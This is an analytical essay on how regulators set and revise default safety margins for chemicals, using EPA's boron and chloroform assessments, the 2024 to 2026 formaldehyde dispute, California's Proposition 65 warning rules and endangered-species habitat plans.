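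| Evidence and defaults | Total factor | Limit before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Rat study only | 100 | 0.103 |
| Clearance data added, EPA defaults | 104 | 0.099 |
| Clearance data added, IPCS defaults | 82 | 0.125 |
| Clearance and filtration data, EPA defaults | 66 | 0.156 |
| Clearance and filtration data, IPCS defaults | 52 | 0.198 |

The entire reduction in the factor from 100 to 66 came from the filtration studies, which were already in the medical literature. On its own, the comparison of clearance in rats and women would have slightly lowered EPA's limit.

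In 2002 EPA asked reviewers whether the IPCS values of 4.0 and 2.5 were the right defaults, and three of the four agreed, with reservations. EPA nevertheless used the even split in its final assessment, reasoning that no data addressed the toxicodynamic part and that any uneven division of the ten would be somewhat arbitrary.

### How the data reached EPA

U.S. Borax, a borate producer, supplied the clearance data after the assessment had already gone through internal and external review, according to EPA's *IRIS Toxicological Review of Boron and Compounds (External Review Draft 2001)*. EPA rewrote the affected sections and put them through internal and external review again.

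The draft that the first reviewers saw already proposed a lower factor for differences between species and kept the full factor of ten for differences among people. Two of the three reviewers agreed with the lower factor, but the third could not support it unless EPA rewrote the section on excretion to show the data. The company's measurements then replaced the general argument that rats and people handle boron similarly, and they gave a value slightly above the default. EPA ended up reducing the factor for differences among people instead.

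All three reviewers of the 2001 draft wanted EPA to use the new data in place of a default, but members of the public criticised how it had done so. The draft compared the rats that cleared boron most slowly with the women who cleared it most slowly. Commenters objected that the samples were large enough to estimate an average but too small to show the extremes. Some suggested using filtration rates to measure variation among people, which the agency eventually did. EPA's *IRIS Toxicological Review and Summary Documents for Boron and Compounds* (2002) presented the revised method for a third external review, limited to that question. The final assessment appeared in June 2004, more than three years after the draft that first contained the company's data.

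Some of the delay came from the lack of a settled procedure. EPA had rules for adjusting the factors for inhaled chemicals but none for swallowed ones. All the reviewers in 2002 supported using chemical-specific factors, but two advised the agency to develop and review the method separately before setting a precedent with boron. EPA replied that boron's simple behaviour in the body made it a suitable first case. Ten years later the agency published general guidance on what it called data-derived extrapolation factors.

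A limit for boron applies to everyone who sells or releases it, including those who did not pay for any studies. Burning coal leaves ash that contains boron, which can seep into groundwater. Because of this problem, EPRI, a research organisation for the electricity industry, reviewed research on boron's toxicity and warned that gaps in the data "may result in more conservative calculations". EPA also reproduced the assessment's toxicity chapters in its *Health Effects Support Document for Boron*, as part of the basis for deciding whether to regulate boron in drinking water.

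### One chemical, many factors

Other bodies that assessed boron in the same period chose quite different factors, though most started from the same dose, 9.6 milligrams, which had not harmed the rats' fetuses. ECETOC, a European centre funded by the chemical industry, reduced the ten between species to 3.16 because rats and people handle boron similarly, and kept the full ten for differences among people. The Institute of Medicine in the United States kept ten between species and used 3 among people, reasoning that people handle boron similarly to one another. Both arrived at about 30. The World Health Organization's drinking-water guidelines used 60, and two scientists who had the new clearance data recommended a range of 22 to 44. EPA, with 66, was the most cautious of those that departed from 100.

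These disagreements arose from judgements about which similarities count as evidence and how many susceptible people a limit should protect, and had little to do with the rats. A company considering such a study can't easily predict how much a good result will reduce the hundredfold factor, even if it can predict the result itself. The IPCS guide narrows the range of outcomes by specifying the calculation, but it doesn't set the percentile, and it requires experts to judge case by case whether data are good enough.

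### How often assessors have the data

In 2005 the World Health Organization knew of only a few risk assessments that had divided the tenfold factors in this way, including those for dioxins, methylmercury, carbamates, the sweetener cyclamate and boron. It expected the necessary data to be missing in the vast majority of cases. The available data usually concerned differences in toxicokinetics between species. Researchers had rarely measured how much people differ in the sensitivity of their tissues, partly because nobody can ethically give volunteers a harmful dose. Laboratory work on human tissue can help, but only if it reproduces the step that causes the harm.

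The method has since become more common. In *Evolution of Chemical-Specific Adjustment Factors (CSAF) Based on Recent International Experience*, Bhat and colleagues (2017) drew on more than 100 case studies from regulators and the scientific literature. That is few compared with the thousands of chemicals in commerce, and it includes examples that researchers worked out but no regulator adopted. Bhat and colleagues also found that assessors often described their data and methods incompletely or inconsistently.

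For many chemicals, collecting these data would not be worthwhile. The World Health Organization advises against the expense and the experiments on animals and people when human exposure is far below harmful doses, because the safety margin then barely restricts exposure. Better data may be justified if exposure is close to those doses. The organization also notes that the amount of data on a substance often depends on its economic importance.

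Boron is near the border between the two situations. American men take in about 1.5 milligrams a day from food, and the default factor of 100 would allow a 60-kilogram woman about 6.2. The choice between 100 and 66 therefore makes no difference for most people, and the kidney data matter mainly where the water is high in boron. Surveys put average dietary intake as high as 3.1 milligrams a day in some groups, and fresh water can contain up to 1.5 milligrams per litre. A 60-kilogram woman with that diet who drank two litres of such water a day would take in 6.1 milligrams, almost exactly the default limit. A factor of 66 would allow her 9.4.

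### Are the defaults cautious?

Toxicologists disagree about whether the tenfold factors are larger than most chemicals require. Martin and colleagues (2013) traced the factors' history in *Dispelling Urban Myths about Default Uncertainty Factors in Chemical Risk Assessment* and argued that the experts who developed them meant them to be adequate, not to cover the worst case. They added that nobody can say whether the resulting limits provide the level of protection regulators usually consider acceptable. Multiplying several factors together is also less protective than it may seem if each factor is close to an average.

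EPA's own reasoning about boron lends some support to this view. Clearance generally rises with body weight to the power of 0.75, so clearance per kilogram falls as animals get larger. The expected toxicokinetic difference between a test animal and a person is therefore their weight ratio to the power of 0.25. For the rats and women in the boron studies, that ratio is 223 and the expected factor is 3.9. EPA acknowledged that the factor for rats should be near 4.0 on average, and that a default should be somewhat larger to allow for chemicals that depart from the average. Its default was 3.16, which is lower than the typical difference between rats and people for chemicals that the kidneys remove unchanged.

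The same formula gives an expected factor of about 6.9 for a 30-gram mouse and 1.6 for a 10-kilogram dog. A single default is therefore too small for mouse studies and larger than needed for dog studies. Two of EPA's reviewers favoured a separate default for each species. The agency agreed that this was probably right but did not make the change, because altering the overall factor of ten would have meant revisiting all its other limits.

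Reviewers also disagreed about variation among people. One told EPA that people differ much more in toxicokinetics than in toxicodynamics, and that the pharmaceutical industry designs its research on that assumption. Another cited data showing that toxicodynamic variation was larger, by a ratio of 3.5 to 1. If the second reviewer was right, the boron assessment narrowed the margin for the smaller source of variation and left the margin for the larger one at its default. EPA kept the even split between the two because its reviewers disagreed.

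These doubts affect who will pay for a study. If a default sits near the middle of the true values, companies will mainly pay to study chemicals they already expect to do well, such as those that the human body clears unusually fast. The published studies may then make the default look more cautious than it is.

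## Chloroform: how much evidence it takes to set a default aside

For boron, EPA assumed that a small enough dose does no harm, and used uncertainty factors to estimate that dose. For chemicals that cause cancer, the agency has usually assumed that no dose is safe. Evidence against this assumption can have a larger effect than reducing a margin by a third, because it can raise a limit from zero to several hundred parts per billion. In the 1990s EPA had to decide whether there was such evidence for chloroform in drinking water.

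### The no-safe-dose default

Researchers test chemicals on animals at high doses because a cancer that occurs in one individual in 100,000 would almost never show up among fifty rats. To estimate the risk at low doses, EPA by default draws a straight line from the range where it has data down to zero. On that line, half the dose carries half the risk, and only a dose of zero carries no risk. The usual justification is that a chemical that damages DNA might start a tumour by altering a single cell.

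At the Stringfellow hazardous waste site in California, EPA set a clean-up goal for chloroform of 6 parts per billion, which it calculated would carry a cancer risk of one in a million. If risk is proportional to concentration, 60 parts per billion would carry a risk of ten in a million, and 300 parts per billion a risk of fifty in a million.

Chloroform forms when water companies add chlorine to kill microbes, so most people who drink chlorinated water swallow a little. Large amounts cause liver and kidney tumours in rodents, apparently without damaging DNA directly. The liver and kidneys turn chloroform into a reactive substance that kills cells, and the surviving cells divide to replace them. Every division can introduce a copying error, so months of cell death and regrowth can lead to cancer. Toxicologists call such a sequence of steps a mode of action. If tumours arise only in this way,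 a dose too small to kill cells should cause no cancer. Mice that received chloroform in corn oil, in one large dose a day, developed liver tumours, while mice that drank similar daily amounts in their water did not.

### From zero to 300 and back

The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to set a goal for each contaminant at a level where no known or anticipated harm occurs, with an adequate margin of safety. A separate, enforceable limit must be as close to the goal as feasible. If no dose of a carcinogen is safe, the goal has to be zero, which EPA proposed for chloroform in July 1994.

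According to Judge Williams (2000) in *Chlorine Chemistry Council and Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a panel of experts convened under EPA's auspices concluded that chloroform was likely to cause cancer in people above a certain range of doses and unlikely to do so below it. EPA agreed in March 1998, although nobody had established the precise mechanism. From the cancer data it calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion, a thousandth of the highest safe level implied by the animal studies, so abandoning the straight-line assumption still left a large safety margin. EPA proposed a goal of 300 parts per billion because chloroform can damage the liver at even lower doses.

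The final rule, in December 1998, put the goal back at zero. EPA wrote that the science behind the threshold approach was "well founded", but it wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board before departing from a long-held policy. The board could not finish before November 1998, the deadline Congress had set for the rule.

The Chlorine Chemistry Council, a trade association, sued EPA over the goal of zero. EPA replied that the goal was not enforceable and so had injured nobody. But manufacturers can be liable for cleaning up contaminated land, and EPA had relied on the no-safe-dose assumption when it chose 6 parts per billion at Stringfellow, compared with an enforceable limit of 100 for chloroform and three related compounds together. The court found it substantially probable that the goal would expose manufacturers to higher clean-up costs. In the terms of the earlier model, avoiding those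 costs was a large part of what the industry stood to gain from evidence of a threshold.

### The ruling of March 2000

On the day of the oral argument, 11 February 2000, EPA released a draft of the board's report, which supported a threshold. The agency soon asked the court to cancel the goal and argued that an opinion was no longer necessary, but the court issued one on 31 March.

The Act requires EPA to use "the best available, peer-reviewed science", and the court held that the agency had openly overridden that science. EPA had argued that a goal above zero would be a major change. Williams called it a change "in result, not in policy", because EPA's proposed 1996 cancer guidelines already said that the straight-line assumption no longer applies when adequate data support a different mode of action. EPA's wish to hear from the board did not justify the zero goal either. Williams reasoned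 that new evidence might always contradict the old, and that "available" cannot mean "expected to be available at some future date". Calling the goal an interim measure did not exempt it, because the statute covers any agency action.

EPA was also unsure how much of people's chloroform exposure comes from drinking water. It had assumed 80 per cent and was considering 20 per cent instead, which would lower the goal to 70. Its lawyer conceded that a goal based on the science would lie between 70 and 300. In Williams's view, this uncertainty might have justified choosing 70, but not a number outside the range.

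EPA's *Removal of the Maximum Contaminant Level Goal for Chloroform* (2000) withdrew the zero goal on 30 May. The agency adopted a new goal, 70 parts per billion, in January 2006, nearly eight years after it first accepted the evidence. The calculation starts from a safe dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day. A 70-kilogram adult who drinks two litres of water a day would reach that dose at 350 parts per billion if water were the only source. If water is allowed 80 per cent of the dose, the goal is 280 parts per billion, which EPA had rounded to 300. If water is allowed 20 per cent, the goal is 70. After EPA dropped the cancer default, a cautious assumption about other sources of chloroform therefore lowered the goal by a factor of four.

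The court did not have to decide how much evidence is enough to set a default aside, because the manufacturers had accepted that the straight-line default was valid and EPA had already said it was persuaded that chloroform was an exception. The Environmental Law Reporter's *International Fabricare Inst. v. EPA* records that in 1992 the same court upheld a goal of zero for perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent. After the chloroform ruling, an agency that wants to keep a default has a reason to avoid announcing that the evidence against it is good.

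### Two standards from one committee

In 1994 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed EPA's methods. At the time EPA kept each default "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", without explaining how much evidence, or how good, would be enough to replace it. The committee agreed that EPA needed a clearer standard but disagreed about what it should be, so it published two rival appendices. *Default and Inference Options* (Wilson, 1998) described the same split across the whole profession. One camp wanted "hard" defaults, which only a substantial body of evidence could replace, while the other would replace a default with whatever specific information an analyst had.

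Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, proposed that EPA list the models that knowledgeable scientists find plausible and adopt the one that tends to give the highest risk. A new model could replace it only if persuasive evidence, reflected in a general consensus of knowledgeable scientists, showed that the new model was now at "the conservative end of the spectrum of plausible assumptions". The old model must therefore have lost its plausibility, and showing that the new one is plausible, or even the most likely, is not enough. Advocates of the new model must persuade most of their colleagues, but a single dissenter can't block them.

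The test is easier to pass for a more alarming model, which becomes the new default as soon as scientists agree that it is plausible. Finkel acknowledged this asymmetry and expected such cases to be rare.

Roger McClellan and Warner North answered him in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They did not object to cautious defaults, but they thought that applying caution again when deciding whether to leave a default set "an excessively high hurdle for the new science". They warned that companies and laboratories would stop doing the research and that risk estimates would stay at their default levels. They wanted scientists to weigh the alternatives case by case, with outside peer review and no sharp threshold. If the default and the alternative were both plausible, they wanted the deciding officials to see both estimates.

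Their example was formaldehyde. The default method put the upper bound on cancer risk from air containing 1 part per million at 16,000 in a million. Researchers then measured how much formaldehyde reached the tissue at risk by counting the places where it had bound protein to DNA. With data from rats the upper bound fell to 2,800 in a million, and with data from monkeys to 330, nearly fifty times lower than the default figure. In each case, the true risk could have been zero. McClellan was not a disinterested observer of such work. Barnard, Morgan and McClellan identify him as a former president of the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology.

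Finkel accepted that caution could stifle research if EPA seemed uninterested in evidence of lower risk. But he argued that far more money and attention already went into theories that would lower risk estimates than into those that would raise them. A cautious default makes use of that tendency, whereas an agency that started from a mid-range estimate would have to find someone else to look for evidence of higher risk.

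He also distinguished the level of caution from its amount. Suppose the best guess at a chemical's potency is 1, with an uncertainty of a factor of 10 in either direction. On a lognormal distribution, the 95th percentile is about 44. If research cuts the uncertainty to a factor of 2 without changing the best guess, the 95th percentile falls to about 3. A regulator that always used the 95th percentile would cut its estimate by a factor of 14 without becoming any less cautious, so the research would be worthwhile even if it didn't lower the best guess.

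That reward depends on gradual progress within one model. With chloroform, scientists had to choose between a theory that predicted a real risk at low doses and one that predicted none. In 1994, neither side wanted EPA to report an average of the two. Finkel would have kept the theory that predicted a risk until a consensus displaced it. McClellan and North would have told officials how likely experts thought each theory was and let the officials decide.

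### The later standards

Under EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines, assessors begin with a critical analysis of all the data and use a default only where the data leave a gap. Previously, they started from the default and asked whether anything justified departing from it. The burden of proof moved less than this suggests, because EPA still needs enough evidence to establish a mode of action that makes a threshold likely at low doses before it can use one. Without that evidence, it extrapolates to low doses in a straight line, so a chemical with no data is treated the same as before.

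In 2009 another committee, with Finkel among its members, returned to the question in the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions*. It advised replacing a default when an alternative is clearly superior, meaning clearly more plausible. A slight advantage is not enough, but the default does not have to be implausible.

| Standard | What displaces the default | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
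| Finkel, 1994 | A consensus that the alternative is the most cautious model still plausible | Advocates of the alternative, unless it is more cautious |
| McClellan and North, 1994 | Peer reviewers' judgement that the specific science is adequate | No fixed burden |
| EPA's proposed guidelines, 1996 | Adequate data that a straight line is not the most reasonable assumption, and sufficient evidence for another mode of action | Advocates of the alternative |
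| EPA's guidelines, 2005 | Data good enough to leave no gap for a default to fill | In practice, advocates of a threshold |
| National Research Council, 2009 | An alternative clearly more plausible than the default | Advocates of the alternative |

Chloroform might have passed all five by February 2000, when the advisory board's draft agreed with the earlier panel. Whether it would have passed in December 1998 is less clear. EPA was in effect waiting for the sort of consensus Finkel wanted, and the court ruled that the agency could not wait once it had reached a conclusion.

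In terms of the earlier model of a firm's decision to test, Finkel emphasised the gain from success, which a cautious default raises, while McClellan and North emphasised the chance of success, which a strict standard lowers.

A strict standard protects the public, though not completely, from science that is weak or biased by interested parties. EPA had decided that certain kidney tumours in male rats are not evidence of a risk to people, because the tumours depend on a protein that people lack. A critic later argued that the evidence cast doubt on the default without firmly supporting any other estimate. Finkel thought the evidence would probably have passed his own test. Under a looser standard, more such cases would pass, and either side could reopen a decision whenever it had a new study or new allies at the agency.

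### Formaldehyde, 2024 to 2026

Manufacturers use formaldehyde in products such as composite wood, plastics and adhesives. It irritates the eyes and nose at low concentrations and can cause cancer at higher ones. In its December 2024 evaluation, EPA estimated the cancer risk with a figure from its central toxicity programme, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS). That figure is based on the assumption that no level of exposure is safe. A year later, EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) proposed dropping the figure and using a threshold instead.

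EPA's reasoning resembles the case for chloroform. On this account, nasal cancer results from repeated cell damage and regrowth, and irritation begins at concentrations too low to cause either. Protecting people from irritation would therefore also protect them from cancer, so no separate cancer estimate would be needed. The agency relied on its Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals, which had reported that most of the information before it "supported a threshold approach". Many committee members thought the IRIS figure ignored strong evidence. The World Health Organization and Health Canada had reached similar conclusions.

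In 2024 EPA took 0.5 parts per million as the concentration that does not irritate volunteers and divided it by 3 to allow for differences among people, which gives about 0.17. The draft starts from 0.3 and divides by 1. As with boron, EPA considered toxicokinetics and toxicodynamics separately and replaced both parts of the default factor of ten. Irritation happens where the gas touches the body, so differences in how people absorb and excrete it hardly matter. For differences in sensitivity, the agency cited a review board's advice that no factor was needed. The chemicals committee had suggested either 1 or 3.

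EPA lowered the starting concentration because hypersensitive volunteers had reported irritation at 0.3 parts per million with peaks of 0.6. It says steady exposure at 0.3 had produced no reported effects, but its own summary of a 1983 experiment by Andersen and Mølhave lists discomfort at 0.24 parts per million after the first two hours. A factor of 1 leaves no margin for error in the starting concentration. The proposed level is also about a third of the concentration at which rats showed no extra cell growth, whereas the chloroform calculation kept a thousandfold margin. EPA can answer that its irritation data come from people, so it need not allow for differences between species.

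The practical effect so far is modest. Inhalation would no longer count towards the finding of unreasonable risk for workers in five uses, including recycling and laboratory chemicals, but EPA still finds that formaldehyde as a whole presents an unreasonable risk. According to EPA's *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde*, the draft needs no further peer review because it follows earlier reviewers' recommendations.

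UCSF PRHE, a programme on reproductive health and the environment at the University of California, San Francisco, argued in *EPA's proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands* (2025) that EPA's draft closely follows what the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, told the agency in May 2024. In comments to EPA, UCSF PRHE added that the agency was assuming zero cancer risk below a set level, for the first time under the amended chemicals law, and would severely underestimate the danger. In *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026), the environmental group NRDC says it expects EPA, if it succeeds, to treat other carcinogens the same way, including hexavalent chromium, a known cause of lung cancer.

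The industry's support for a threshold does not make it wrong, since EPA's advisers also favoured one. The American Chemistry Council's *EPA's TSCA Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* praises the draft for following those advisers and criticises the IRIS programme's methods as flawed. But the evidence is more contested than it was for chloroform. The monkey and rat studies showed that formaldehyde binds to DNA directly, and the no-safe-dose default exists to cover that kind of damage. Two parts of EPA also read the evidence in opposite ways within sixteen months. Finkel's test would keep the default, because there is no general consensus. Under the 2009 standard, the answer depends on which panel one trusts. The chloroform ruling doesn't settle it either, since it stops EPA from acting against its own scientific findings, and here the findings have changed.

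EPA took comments until 2 February 2026, and in October NRDC still described the change as unfinished. Meanwhile the agency has turned against the programme that produced the earlier figure. In April its deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, wrote to staff in a memorandum, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026), that stacking cautious assumptions can produce a "safe" level far below what occurs in nature. He cited criticism that the IRIS value for ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, was at least 10,000 times lower than levels naturally present in the human body. That comparison is awkward for EPA, but it does not prove that extra exposure is harmless, because if the straight-line assumption is right, the body's own ethylene oxide also causes some cancers.

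Finkel had replied to the general complaint in 1994, arguing that when uncertainty is wide, a few very high possible values pull up the average. With an uncertainty of a factor of 25 in either direction, the 95th percentile is close to the mean, so an estimate that looks extreme may be about what a neutral decision maker would use.

Fotouhi told EPA's offices to review their past use of IRIS values and, in future, to choose their own uncertainty factors and dose-response curve shapes. The IRIS library holds more than 500 assessments, according to ProPublica. Targ, Leopold and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, point out in *EPA Moves to Dismantle the IRIS Centralized Chemical Risk Assessment* that the memorandum supplies no replacement values, so companies in the middle of clean-ups or permit negotiations can't be sure which figures apply. States may keep the old values or write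 their own, and a company that sells in several states may find it simplest to follow the strictest values.

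## Proposition 65 and habitat plans: harsh rules with a way out

In the disputes over chloroform and formaldehyde, EPA had to justify its figures before it could impose them. California's voters put the burden of proof on business in 1986, when they approved Proposition 65 by about two to one. The law requires a business to warn people it exposes to a chemical on an official list, unless it can prove the exposure is small enough. Karkkainen treats the law as the model case of a penalty default in regulation.

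### The duty to warn

California publishes a list of chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. The list now has about 900 entries, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend the law. A carcinogen can be listed by the state's own experts or based on a finding by one of five other bodies, including EPA and the World Health Organization's cancer agency, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025). It can also be listed because a government requires it to be labeled as a carcinogen. Evidence from animals alone is enough to list a chemical.

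A business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable warning" before it knowingly exposes anyone in California to a listed chemical, including customers, workers and neighbours. The penalty for failing to warn is up to $2,500 a day for each violation. The Attorney General and local prosecutors can sue. If they don't act within 60 days of a formal notice, any person acting in the public interest can sue instead. A private plaintiff who wins keeps a quarter of the penalty and recovers reasonable legal fees.

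A business doesn't have to warn people about a chemical if a lifetime of exposure at the same level would cause no more than one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people. The business has to prove this with evidence as sound as the evidence used to list the chemical. Karkkainen describes a 2001 case in which plaintiffs sued dentists for not warning patients about the mercury in their fillings. The plaintiffs offered no evidence that the fillings did any harm, but the court held that the dentists had to prove there was no significant risk.

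For a factory that releases a chemical into the air, that proof requires a complex risk assessment, which opponents can dispute in court. A factory that gives a warning instead can still be sued. It can put up signs, send letters or buy newspaper advertisements, but first it has to work out who breathes its emissions. Plaintiffs have won cases by arguing that a warning reached too few people or the wrong neighbourhoods.

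### Why firms wanted the state to set standards

The state can end this uncertainty by publishing an exposure level for a chemical. A business that stays below the level has no duty to warn and no liability. The law allows but does not require the state to set these levels, so businesses had a reason to help it do so. Under most federal laws, by contrast, a chemical's makers face no burden until a standard is set.

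David Roe, Proposition 65's principal author, was defending his own work when he compared California's record with EPA's. In *Toxic Chemical Control Policy*, Roe (2002) reports that California set 282 levels in less than five years and spent about $5 million a year doing so. Over the same period, EPA spent about $81 million a year on assessing chemical risks and produced at most a tenth as many standards. Under one section of the Clean Air Act, it had set seven in twenty years.

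California's officials set exposure levels for 140 carcinogens using a quick, standardised procedure that they admitted was not their usual practice. Companies often sue over such shortcuts, but nobody challenged any of these levels in court, presumably because a company that won would have had no level at all.

Roe considered other explanations. The state government was not especially keen on the law. Governor George Deukmejian had campaigned against it, and his first list had only 29 chemicals, although the statute clearly pointed to about 200. The courts overruled him. Some of the levels were also hard to meet. The level for lead, 0.5 micrograms a day, was at least ten times stricter than various federal standards, and makers of taps, glazed dishes and calcium supplements had to work hard to comply.

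It is less clear how much new information the law produced. *Framing Rules* (Karkkainen 2008) says that companies and trade associations came forward with "voluminous information" on toxicity and exposure, and that the state set nearly 300 levels within a few months. Roe, whom Karkkainen cites, gives a more modest account, in which companies cooperated closely over several years but most of the research behind the levels came from "EPA file cabinets". On that evidence, Proposition 65 was very good at getting officials to use existing science and companies to accept the result, but there is much less evidence that it led anyone to run new experiments.

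The law also gives companies no reason to test a chemical that is not on the list. The duty to warn begins only after someone has found evidence of harm, and Karkkainen points out that thousands of common chemicals have never had even basic toxicity tests. A company that voluntarily tests one risks a bad result that it would have to disclose.

### Emissions of listed chemicals

Large factories in every state must report their toxic emissions to a federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Roe used it to compare California with the rest of the country. Between 1988 and 1997, reported air emissions of the carcinogens and reproductive toxins on California's list fell by about 85 per cent in California and about 50 per cent elsewhere.

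California's own strict air pollution laws might account for the difference, so Roe looked at the chemicals that Californian factories reported to the register but that were not on the Proposition 65 list. Emissions of those chemicals fell only about as much as emissions in the rest of the country. The cause was therefore unlikely to be something that affected all pollution in California.

Another Californian measure aimed at the most dangerous chemicals could still explain the gap. The state passed an Air Toxics Hot Spots Act in 1987, the year before Roe's comparison begins. Michael Barsa, whose review of the evidence Karkkainen cites, listed other influences, including conventional regulation, voluntary programmes by industry, changing attitudes and the federal register. The register covers the whole country, so it can't explain the gap on its own, but it may explain much of the fall in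 both places.

The factories also reported these figures themselves, in pounds. A pound of one chemical can be a thousand times as toxic as a pound of another, so risk may have fallen by much more or much less than the 85 per cent fall in weight. And even if Proposition 65 caused the entire difference, it may have reduced pollution without prompting any research into the chemicals, because a factory that stops using a solvent has no need to find out how dangerous it was.

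### The label as a cheap exit

Warnings on consumer products are much simpler. The state has written standard wording for labels, and a manufacturer that uses it is safe from private lawsuits over its warning. The label for food says that eating the product "can expose you to" a named chemical known to the state to cause cancer. Until 2018, the label did not have to name the chemical. A manufacturer can print the label without testing the product or knowing whether the exposure is above the official level.

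In terms of the earlier model, a firm's gain from a good test result is the sales it would have lost because of the label. If shoppers ignore the label, the gain is close to zero, and the firm will not test even if the test is cheap. If shoppers avoid labelled products, the firm has a reason to measure the chemical and remove it. Karkkainen reports that manufacturers did this with some products, taking lead out of taps, ceramics, crystal glass and the foil caps on wine bottles. Attorney General Rob Bonta makes a similar claim about infant formula and vitamin supplements in a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026).

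The warning label becomes a weaker penalty as more firms accept it, because shoppers who see warnings on everything stop reading them. California officials acknowledged the danger of "warning fatigue" when they considered labels for a chemical that forms in cooked food.

Many firms do neither and are sued. Bureau Veritas' *CA Proposition 65* (2026), a bulletin from a product-testing company, reports 215 settlements and judgments over metals in the first quarter of 2026. That was half of the total, which implies about 430 in all. The same calculation with Bureau Veritas' quarterly figures for 2025 gives roughly 1,800 for the year. Lead was the chemical in more than half of them.

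Settlements can be too small to pay for much toxicology. In an April 2025 settlement covering nine seafood products, the company Jayone agreed to pay $30,000 in penalties and $35,000 in fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California AG Resolves Litigation Alleging Elevated Levels of Cadmium and Lead* (2026).

Some settlements have not even led to a warning. In 2024 the Attorney General objected that a settlement with Bumble Bee Foods would let consumers' exposure to mercury rise without any label, but the court approved it. California responded with a law, enacted on 27 September 2026, that requires courts to find a public benefit before they approve a private settlement. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026), courts must presume a benefit if the company reduces exposure or provides a new warning, and a company can add a warning without learning anything about its product.

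### Acrylamide and the burden of proof

Food companies have found another way to avoid the duty to warn. Acrylamide is an industrial chemical that California listed as a carcinogen in 1990. In 2002 researchers discovered that it also forms in potatoes, grain products and coffee when they are fried, baked or roasted. The state considered exempting cooked food but never did, and in 2019 the California Chamber of Commerce sued, arguing that the warnings violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to make people say things they dispute. A government can readily require a business to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", but any other compelled statement must pass a stricter test.

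Acrylamide causes tumours in rats and mice, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency classes it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". An epidemiologist hired by the Chamber reviewed 62 studies of people and found none showing that acrylamide in food increases the risk of cancer. The state's expert replied that such studies are poor at detecting this kind of cancer, and that people and rodents process the chemical in similar ways. On 2 May 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled that the warnings for acrylamide in food were misleading and controversial, and permanently barred the state from enforcing them. Covington's *California's Prop 65 Warnings for Dietary Acrylamide Deemed Unconstitutional* (2025) notes that the court suggested California could pay for its own advertising or educational campaigns instead. The state appealed in June 2025, and LexBlog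 reported that mediation was due in February 2026.

The ruling reverses the burden of proof. Proposition 65 requires a food company to prove that its acrylamide poses no significant risk, whereas the First Amendment requires the state to prove that the warning is factual. An appeals court had already held in March 2022 that the state had not proved this, according to CalChamber Alert's *Appeals Court Sides with CalChamber in Prop. 65 Ruling on Acrylamide* (2022), the Chamber's own account. Scientific uncertainty used to expose companies to lawsuits, but for acrylamide it now protects them. A company that can show that scientists disagree doesn't need to show that its product is safe, and it has little reason to pay for a study that might settle the question.

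Arnold & Porter's *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins Prop 65 Cancer Warnings for DEA in Cosmetics* (2026) lists four such injunctions so far. The other three concern the weedkiller glyphosate, the pigment titanium dioxide and, since June 2026, diethanolamine, an ingredient of shampoos and lotions. The Attorney General agreed to the diethanolamine injunction without conceding the constitutional point, and can ask the court to lift it if the facts or the law change. New evidence of harm could therefore bring the warnings back, but cosmetics makers are unlikely to look for it. The constitutional argument works only where the science is in dispute, so it is little help to the many companies facing claims over lead.

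### A margin of a thousand

For chemicals that harm reproduction, the statute sets the warning threshold at one-thousandth of the dose at which researchers observed no effect. The factor of 1,000 is a minimum that applies however good the evidence is.

Evidence can still change the dose that the factor applies to. Suppose the highest dose without an effect in rats is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, making the threshold 0.01. The threshold doubles if a better study finds no effect at 20, and halves if it finds harm at 10 but none at 5. A company may therefore have a reason to repeat a weak animal study, despite the risk of a lower threshold. But it has no reason to study how human kidneys handle the chemical, because no result could reduce the factor.

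If California's rule applied to boron, the kidney data behind EPA's limit of 0.2 milligrams per kilogram a day would be irrelevant. The threshold would be one-thousandth of the 9.6 milligrams per kilogram a day that did not harm rat fetuses, or about 0.6 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram woman. American men get more than twice that from their food. A fixed factor is quick to apply and leaves companies only the animal study to dispute, but for a well-studied chemical it can require warnings about exposures that other regulators consider safe.

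### Habitat plans

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to "take" an endangered animal, which includes harming it. Federal regulations define harm to include changes in habitat that kill or injure animals by disrupting their breeding, feeding or shelter. A landowner may therefore be unable to cut timber or build houses on land where a protected species lives, whatever the cost.

Karkkainen describes how Congress came to allow exceptions to this prohibition. Developers could not build on San Bruno Mountain, south of San Francisco, because protected butterflies lived there. They offered to build on less of the land, keep most of the rest as a reserve, replace invasive plants with native ones the butterflies needed, and pay for the reserve's upkeep. A two-year biological study had concluded that the butterflies would lose their habitat even without development. The US Fish and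 Wildlife Service liked the proposal but had no power to accept it, so in 1982 Congress created a permit for such cases. An applicant must submit a habitat conservation plan that minimises and mitigates the harm, and the project must not appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery in the wild.

For years hardly any landowners applied, even though the prohibition was as severe on paper as it would ever be. A plan was expensive to prepare, and the approval standards were so vague that a landowner could not count on getting the permit. The Service also enforced the prohibition only patchily, so a landowner who quietly went ahead without a permit would probably not be caught. In terms of the earlier model, the gain from a permit was too small to justify an expensive application that might fail.

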